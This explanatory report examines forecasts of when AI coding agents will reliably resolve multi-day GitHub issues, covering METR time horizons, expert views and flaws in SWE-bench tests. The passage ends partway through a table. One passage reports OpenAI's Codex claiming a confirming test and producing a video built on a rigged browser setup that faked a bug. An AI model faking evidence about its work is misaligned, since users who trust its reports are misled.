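Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has made the forecast closest to ordinary software work. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, argues that Anthropic's timeline for human-level AI is too short. But it predicts that by early 2027 AIs will succeed on their own, more often than not, at tasks that would take a research engineer at an AI company a full working day, if the engineer has the right skills but doesn't know much about the particular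 task.

This fits METR's trend at the time, which implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. The author halved METR's horizons to estimate performance on a company's internal tasks, which reduces 16 hours to an eight-hour working day. Mythos Preview reached both of the trend's figures by May, about seven months early.

Redwood's forecast is about work inside an AI company, which can train a model on its own codebase, while most open-source projects can't. "More often than not" is also a lower bar than 80%, and one-day tasks are at the short end of multi-day issues, so the forecast could come true while agents still fail on most issues that take three days.

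Cotra's forecasts rose sharply during 2026. In January she predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. After METR measured Opus 4.6, she guessed that by December agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

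### Long projects as chains of shorter tasks

METR has no tasks that take weeks, so its data can't show how agents will do on them. In the same post as her revised guess, Cotra argues that the step from days to months may be easier than it looks because longer projects are easier to divide among several people. A one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is very hard to divide because each action depends on the one before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other. In a month-long project, such as building an online shop, different people can build the checkout and the inventory panel at the same time. Projects that take years of work nearly always need dividing.

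On this view, many large projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If that were entirely true, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks could handle a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records so that no agent had to remember the whole project.

This would also change how to interpret METR's trend. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the time one person needs. The two are nearly the same for METR's current tasks, but a team needs less time than one person once a task is long enough to divide among its members. If the colleague is right, horizons measured in one person's time should soon start to grow faster than exponentially.

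Cotra doubts that the division will fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that never gets written down in the tickets. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for agents without that sense might itself take two months. But she thinks the division could work for a surprisingly large class of software, because agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams do.

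Much depends on what "consistently" means. If a project has ten pieces and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes all ten only 11% of the time, compared with 90% if it succeeds at each piece 99% of the time. METR can't yet measure 99% horizons, and estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. An 80% success rate is enough if something catches every failure and the agent can try again, since each piece then takes 1.25 attempts on average. Retrying wouldn't help with pieces that the agent fails every time.

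Redwood Research's later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, supports the idea that ease of checking is what matters. It reports demonstrations in which AIs with only moderately sophisticated harnesses completed software projects that would take people months or years. In every demonstration, it was easy to check whether the software worked.

The argument is weaker for multi-day issues than for larger projects. A three-day issue is closer in size to Cotra's browser game, whose parts are hard to separate, than to her month-long project. GitHub issues also usually lack tests that would show an agent which part of its fix is wrong. The forecast for these issues therefore depends mostly on METR's trend continuing for about three more doublings, or five to seven if issue length is measured by the maintainer's time.

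## The view that reliable resolution is further off

If METR's trend continues and agents reach 80% success on three-day tasks, a maintainer who gives an agent 100 issues of that length will get back about 20 wrong fixes without knowing which ones they are, so someone will still have to check every change. People who think reliable resolution is further off argue that agents must fail far less often before anyone can stop checking, and that this will take longer than the trend suggests. The best-known arguments come from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models.

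### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it would take about ten years before people could use an agent the way they use an employee or an intern. He said the estimate was partly intuition, but he also based it on the history of self-driving cars. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986, and in about 2014 an early Waymo car gave Karpathy a perfect drive around Palo Alto. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready, but in 2025 he still considered it far from finished.

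He explains this as a "march of nines", in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

A success rate of p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 50% is 0.3 nines, 80% is 0.7 and 99% is 2. By Karpathy's rule, going from 80% to 99% therefore takes more than three times as much work as going from 50% to 80%. At Tesla's pace, going from 80% to 99% would take two to three years, and going from 80% to 99.9% would take four to six. But the rule is about work, and AI companies could do the same work faster by spending more.

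Karpathy thinks self-driving took so long because failures can do serious harm. He thinks failures in production code can too, since one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, but he exempts casual projects. Many GitHub issues probably fall in between. For example, the maintainer of a documentation generator can usually undo a bad fix before it does much harm.

Patel objected that self-driving researchers spent much of that time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still make many mistakes and have gaps in what they can do. Patel also pointed out that running another copy of a model is much cheaper than building another car, and Karpathy agreed that software should spread faster. He added that driverless cars still depend on people, who now work out of sight in remote control centres.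 A coding agent similarly depends on people if someone has to check its patches.

Karpathy called autocomplete his "sweet spot" in the interview, as Alberto (2026) recalls in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, but he soon changed his mind about the usefulness of agents. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He joined Anthropic in May, so he now has a stake in the success of coding agents.

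In January Karpathy advised anyone with code that matters to watch agents "like a hawk", and in February he said they still needed human direction, judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026). This is consistent with the march of nines, because an agent can become very useful well before it is 99% reliable. But in October he didn't foresee how much agents would improve by December, which is a reason to doubt his ten-year estimate.

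### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the alarm that followed METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. He argues that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance. METR's 80% graph has a similar shape but much shorter horizons, and there is no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. He also compares extrapolating the trend to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling it until college.

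METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need extra, very short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably.

METR's formula still gives a rough idea of how long the wait could be. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 289 minutes and whose value of 1/β was 1.71, it works out as follows:

- The 95% horizon is 289 × (1/19)^1.71, or just under two minutes.
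- The 99% horizon is 289 × (1/99)^1.71 minutes, or about seven seconds.
- Raising the 95% horizon to 24 hours takes 9.6 doublings, and raising the 99% horizon to 24 hours takes 13.7.

If the time horizon at every success rate doubles every four months, counting from the model's release in November 2025, agents would reach 95% success on three-day tasks in early 2029 and 99% in mid-2030. If each doubling takes 207 days, they would reach those rates in 2031 and 2033. This is a strong form of the case for a longer wait because it holds even if METR's trend continues.

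These dates are probably too late, since the curve seems to underestimate agents on short tasks. *Claude Opus 4.6* had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour on METR's curve, which implies success rates mostly between 80% and 90% on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, it solved 94% of those tasks. But it solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person less than four minutes, so it had not reached 99% even on the shortest tasks. Some of those failures may be due to faults in the tasks.

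Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses rather than from larger models. He expects these techniques to work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. His argument is a reason to doubt that AI will soon be good at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will resolve most GitHub issues. It matters most for issues without a clear test of success.

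Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a different criticism, that METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. A constant error in those estimates would only shift the forecast dates, as the gap between contractors and maintainers does. An error that varied with task length would matter more.

### How errors add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows the same calculation for other step counts and success rates.

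| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A run can include hundreds of tool calls, so an agent would need three or four nines of reliability (99.9% or 99.99%) on each step to be dependable over a whole issue. This is why the argument fits well with Karpathy's.

The usual reply is that most mistakes don't ruin the result, because the agent can test its work and fix them. Karpathy has described an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes and solved the problems it ran into without help. *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him describing an agent that "debugs things in the loop".

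Self-correction can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of its mistakes, 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it finishes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. It would need to repair about 78% of its mistakes to succeed 80% of the time.

But an agent may not notice a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the issue, because its own tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. In the Sphinx task from the first section, for example, the faulty edit would have passed a test that only reproduced the reported problem. Karpathy similarly complained in January that models make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking.

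*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a worse case from 2025, in which Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that it had written a test confirming it. It then made a video showing the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the video showed an artificial browser setup designed to produce a fake failure. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still thought it had saved him a lot of time, but only because he had checked. The models he used came out before the improvement that Karpathy noticed in December.

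Kwa and colleagues list the possibility of irreversible mistakes among 16 factors that make tasks "messier" and worsen agents' results. This factor matters less for GitHub issues, because the agent usually edits a copy of the code and can start again.

METR's data offers a partial test of the compounding argument. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The measured ratios are larger, from about 4 to nearly 11. So as tasks get longer, success rates fall more slowly than simple compounding predicts, as we would expect if agents repair many of their mistakes.

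Two other explanations are possible. One is how METR fits its curves. Applying the largest corrections from METR's alternative curves would cut Opus 4.5's ratio from nearly 11 to about 3.5, close to the ratio for simple compounding. The other is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent always solved half of the tasks at each length and never solved the rest, its success rate would stay at 50% even if it never corrected a mistake. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at some tasks and failed every attempt at others of similar length, which suggests that differences in difficulty are part of the explanation.

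A more direct test would be to give agents half-finished fixes containing known mistakes, some that the project's tests would reveal and some that they wouldn't, and count how many the agents repair. If agents repaired most mistakes of both kinds, the compounding argument would be much weaker. If they repaired only those that existing tests reveal, it would still apply to most real issues, which arrive without tests. Researchers could also run the same long task many times. Failures at different points would suggest that small mistakes accumulate, while failures at the same point would suggest that the agent lacks some ability, in which case more checking wouldn't help much.

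### The forecasting panel's dates

Neither Karpathy nor Marcus gives a date for agents that can reliably resolve issues. The closest thing to a date is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The experts come from several fields. In an earlier round, reported in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and the rest came from industry, economics and policy think tanks.

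The institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks requiring eight hours or more of human expert effort, on METR's measure. It also asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The table shows each group's median answers. The last column shows the horizon doubling time that the two forecasts imply, if "2030" means the end of 2030.

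| Group | Longest 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | nearly 8 years |

All three groups expected progress to be much slower than METR's trend. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, so an eight-hour horizon is only 1.4 doublings away. AI systems would reach it in about late October 2026 at four months per doubling, or February 2027 at 207 days. The doubling times implied by the groups' forecasts are rough, because the medians come from separate questions and may come from different forecasters. A forecaster's median date also reflects the chance that progress stalls.

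The forecasts for the end of 2026 soon looked too low. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the experts' median of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months. METR published its result for Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The model's horizon was already above the public's median and 18 minutes short of the experts'. Many panelists had probably answered by then, so their later dates may not reflect that result.

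An eight-hour task is also shorter than most multi-day issues, and METR's tasks are more clearly specified than real work. A panelist who forecast 2030 for these tasks would presumably forecast a later date for agents that reliably resolve most multi-day issues.

### Why benchmarks have fallen so quickly

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why agents keep scoring well on new benchmarks so soon after release, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro within eight months. Forecasters have also underestimated progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, within months of an earlier survey, a model scored more than twice what the panel's median expert had predicted for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems.

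Karpathy's rule offers part of an explanation. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, a gain of only about 0.6 of a nine. A benchmark can therefore go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved while agents are still working on the first nine.

But the pace is a problem for a ten-year forecast. If agents keep gaining 0.6 of a nine every eight months, they would go from 80% to 99% on SWE-Bench Pro in about a year and a half. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fit the view better. They rose at a rate of one nine every 28 months between August 2024 and August 2025, then slowed to one every 50 months. That could mean that reliability gets harder to improve as agents get better, but faulty tests that reject correct fixes would also slow the scores. A forecast of a long wait needs evidence that gains on SWE-Bench Pro will slow in the same way, or that the benchmark's scores overstate how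 many real issues agents can resolve.

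## Whether benchmark scores reflect ability or flawed and leaked tasks

The jump in scores on SWE-Bench Pro and the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified reflect changes in agents' ability only if a pass means that the agent fixed the issue and a fail means that it didn't. Bad tests can fail a correct fix or pass an incomplete one. The original fix may also have leaked, so that the model reproduces it from its training data or finds it on the computer where it is working.

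| Fault | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular way of writing the fix | A working fix fails | Too low |
| The tests check for things that the description leaves out or contradicts | An agent that does what the description asks fails | Too low |
| The tests check too little | An incomplete fix passes | Too high |
| The original fix was in the training data | The model recalls it | Too high |
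| The agent can look up the original fix during the run | The agent copies it | Too high |

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its audit of February 2026, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

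- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow. They enforced details of how the fix was written, so many working fixes failed.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide. They checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- The other seven (5.1%) had a mixture of faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had narrow tests. The issue asked for the tool's diagrams to show Python's type hints. The maintainers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

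One SymPy task had tests that checked for more than its description asked. The task came from a pull request that fixed three separate bugs in the same function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the ones OpenAI audited but only 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% can't be applied to the rest because OpenAI audited the tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. Since o3 consistently passed the other 362, their tests can't be impossible to satisfy. They could still be too easy, but the audit would have missed that because o3 would tend to pass tasks with weak tests.

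In an earlier review for the research group Epoch AI, in June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that a smaller share of the benchmark's tasks, 5% to 10%, was flawed. They started from 85 tasks that none of the five best agents on the public leaderboard had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 of those (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved gave 10%.

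Both reviews looked at the hardest tasks, so they differ mainly in how many of those they judged faulty. Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict, which makes it unlikely that they just applied a lower standard. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable, since OpenAI had six reviewers per task and didn't have to extrapolate from 40 cases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although it still cites the old estimate.

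### How much models remember

OpenAI also found signs that models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests need a new parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning for that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash stated the new rule for valid usernames that the fix had introduced. GPT-5 could see the real fixes and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest examples for hints.

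OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They gave each model a task's ID and revealed the issue text piece by piece, but gave it no access to the code. Human experts noted when the model produced details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model showed signs of a leak on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% seems to include cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well might do without having seen the issue in training.

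To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. They renamed files, classes and functions, so Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reworded the issues, changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They did not change the bug or the tests used to judge success.

GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering scores by six to seven points in the three models where they tested it separately. Rewording the issue made almost no difference.

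One objection is that LedgerSuite is a confusing name for a set of database queries, and confusing names would slow down anyone. Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 issues written after GPT-5.4 mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. If the disguise had cut its successes by a quarter, as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15. With so few successes, the test supports their explanation, but not very strongly. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, so the effect on the leading agents could be larger or smaller.

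Some of this advantage carries over to new issues. An agent that fixes a new Django issue will also know Django's names and layout. In one case, the disguise raised the number of actions an agent needed from 37 to 217, though the agent produced the same patch. But an agent won't have seen the fix for a new issue, and it will be less familiar with a private or little-known project.

### What the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified means

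The slow pace of one nine every 50 months comes from a gain of only about 30 tasks in the six months before the audit, from 375 to 405. But 82 of the tasks are flawed, so what matters is how many of the other 418 each model solved. There are several possibilities:

- If neither model passed any flawed task, the success rate on the other 418 rose from 90% to 97%. That is a pace of one nine in about a year.
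- If both models passed 31 flawed tasks, as many as the near-impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, the rate rose from 82% to 89%. That is one nine in a little over two years, about the same pace as the year before.
- If only the later model passed 31 flawed tasks, the rate stayed at about 90%, and all of the apparent progress came from guessing or remembering what the tests wanted.

The slowdown is weak evidence that reliability gets harder to improve. OpenAI argues that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. That may be right, but settling it would require knowing how many flawed tasks each model passed over time, which OpenAI hasn't published.

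### The limit on SWE-Bench Pro scores

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, their tests, and models' attempts to solve them. OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex ran the tests and examined the code, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks were judged broken. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken.

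OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

1. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify.
2. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
3. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.
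4. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Low-coverage tests are the only fault that raises scores. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks and the agents found it in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks with weak tests produce fewer failures.

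The other three kinds limit how high a score can go, because an agent that fixes exactly what each description asks for would fail these tasks unless it guessed what the tests required. The table gives a rough estimate of the limit, with percentages converted to numbers of tasks.

| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Broken tasks with low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
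| Broken tasks that a good fix would fail | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score without passing any of those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Such tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least | 26 | 36 |

The best reported score of 80.3% is above both limits. A model with that score must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that an agent can't fairly be expected to solve, and more if it failed any of the fair ones. It could have passed them by following the conventions of the surrounding code, by luck, or by knowing the original fix. The engineers often found several faults in one task, so some of the 69 low-coverage tasks may also be unfair, which would make the true limit somewhat lower.

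OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, since its models compete on these benchmarks. In June the ranking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong, reports a result similar to OpenAI's. Its audit of the whole benchmark found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If 24% are unsolvable, the highest fair score would be 76%, almost the same as in the table. If 15% are, it would be 85%, and a model could reach 80.3% without passing any unfair task.

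OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without naming a replacement. The main problem for the forecasts is that the benchmark can't measure high reliability. An agent that solved 99% of the fair tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 75%. So if scores soon stop rising, agents may still be improving, and forecasters can't extend the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% up to 99%.

### Fixes left in the commit history

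Agents can also find the answer while they work. Most software projects track changes with Git, which saves each change as a "commit" that anyone with a copy of the project can read. The public copies of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks show the code as it was before the fix, but many still contain later commits, including the fix. An agent can find it with an ordinary command that lists commits.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that in May 2026 Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, found agents passing tasks this way. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason.

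Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, measured the effect in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 17 models on the public tasks with and without the later commits, and blocked internet access both times.

| Model | With later commits | Without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
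| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

The other 11 models changed by less than two points. The size of the effect depends on how often a model looks at the history, which a harness can change. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing, it scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% when there were no later commits to find.

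The leak distorts comparisons between models more than the overall level of scores. Opus 4.6 scored almost three points higher than Opus 4.5 when the later commits were available, and three points lower when they weren't. But when CAIS closed the same leak in its own check, Opus 4.6 still scored higher than Anthropic had reported. So copied fixes don't explain the scores that companies published for those models, and the choice of harness can matter as much as the leak.

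Other benchmarks have had the same problem. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, held the original fixes. After the fixes were removed, Claude Opus 4.7's score on 300 tasks fell by eight points and Kimi 2.6's by five, and none of the eight models tested improved.

An agent that passes a benchmark task by finding the fix in the repository's history has not shown that it could resolve an open issue, because nobody has written that fix yet. Reading the history is still a sensible way to debug, and a human developer would do the same.

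### Patches that stop the crash but fail the maintainers' tests

Weak tests are the hardest fault to notice because people investigate failures more often than passes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measures how much difference weak tests can make. The researchers, from Northwestern University, collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Each bug came with a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers it.

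Many security benchmarks count a bug as fixed if the proof of concept no longer works. Le and colleagues ran the proof of concept ten times on each patched program, then ran the project's existing tests and the tests the maintainers wrote for their own fix.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
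| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests caught few of the bad patches, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

One bug was in range(), a function in the programming language PHP that makes a list of values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The maintainers corrected the check that decides whether the endpoints are text. A cruder patch adds a check where the crash happened and raises an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests, but the cruder one rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept. It fails only the test the maintainers added with their fix.

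In Le and colleagues' data, the share of bugs whose fixes passed the maintainers' tests rose by 17 points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the share that no longer crashed rose by 12.5 points. These figures don't support their conclusion that newer models get much better at stopping crashes but only marginally better at passing the maintainers' tests.

The 30-point gap for Opus 4.7 shows how far a score can rise when a benchmark leaves out the tests that came with the maintainers' fix, or when those tests are weak. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro already use those tests, so the gap doesn't mean that SWE-bench scores are 30 points too high. The researchers kept only bugs whose fix came with meaningful new tests, so their sample probably favours well-maintained projects.

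The maintainers' tests can also reject correct fixes. Le and colleagues warn that some may be too narrow, like the Pylint test that requires a function with a particular name. In one run, an agent fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework, and added its own tests to a file the maintainers had also changed. The grader couldn't insert the maintainers' tests into the altered file, so it recorded a failure. The researchers changed their harness to prevent this, but narrow tests are harder to correct for. A maintainer might have accepted some of Opus 4.7's 33 rejected patches, but finding out how many would take someone who knows the project.

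## Whether maintainers would merge what passes the tests

Maintainers can also reject patches that pass a project's tests. In METR's March 2026 study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains pytest, a tool for testing Python code. The share of tasks that agents resolved was on average 24.2 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7) by the maintainers' judgement than by the hidden tests, after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected code written by people.

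### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, in which five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), attempted the same 95 tasks. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of them. But METR didn't pick the 31 at random, and OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about one in six Verified tasks, so the tests may wrongly fail more patches than this check suggests.

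The maintainers reviewed each patch as a pull request on a private copy of the project, with the code as it stood before the real fix. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

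METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review easier to pass than a real one. They also saw several patches for the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of either.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge. To measure this, METR mixed 47 reference patches, which the projects had already merged, with the models' patches. The four maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The hidden-test scores need no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

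The gap between test scores and merge decisions was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. The average rates follow from these two gaps:

- Dividing by 0.68 raises a merge rate by 47% of its value.
- The adjustment raised the average merge rate by 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so the unadjusted rate was 10.7/0.47, or about 23% of all tasks.
- The test pass rate was 34.9 points higher, or about 58%.
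- The adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the test pass rate, or about 33%.

The maintainers would have merged about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. In the earlier example, agents resolved most issues only if at least about 70% of their passing patches were good enough to merge. At 58%, they would resolve 42% of all issues and 46% of the small ones.

The 58% is uncertain, partly because the baseline comes from only 47 patches, a source of error that METR's error bars leave out. The true acceptance rate for reference patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which puts the adjusted share of passing patches between 49% and 73%. In the same example, agents would then resolve between 35% and 53% of all issues. The study is evidence against the claim that agents of that period resolved most issues, but it doesn't quite rule it out.

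The adjustment could also be biased in either direction. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose that half of 100 patches are good, and that maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They would accept 39 patches, and the adjustment would estimate that 57% are good, although only 50% are.

The reference patches had already been through review, and their developers could revise them in response, while the agents' patches were first drafts. Maintainers would probably accept fewer than 68% of human first drafts, so the comparison disadvantages the agents. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the real fixes, which would raise the baseline and lower the agents' adjusted rates.

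The maintainers' progress estimates suggest that they rejected much of the human code over small points. They rated the reference patches 90% complete on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% complete. When METR repeated its analysis counting any patch rated at least 80% complete as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. About 59% of the patches that passed the tests met this looser standard, compared with the 39% that the maintainers would have merged.

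### Why maintainers rejected working patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality included long-winded code and code that ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The hidden tests had checked too little to catch these errors.

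The reasons varied by model. The table also gives METR's estimates of each model's 50% time horizon on these tasks, first with success based on the hidden tests and then on the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | Main change in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | |
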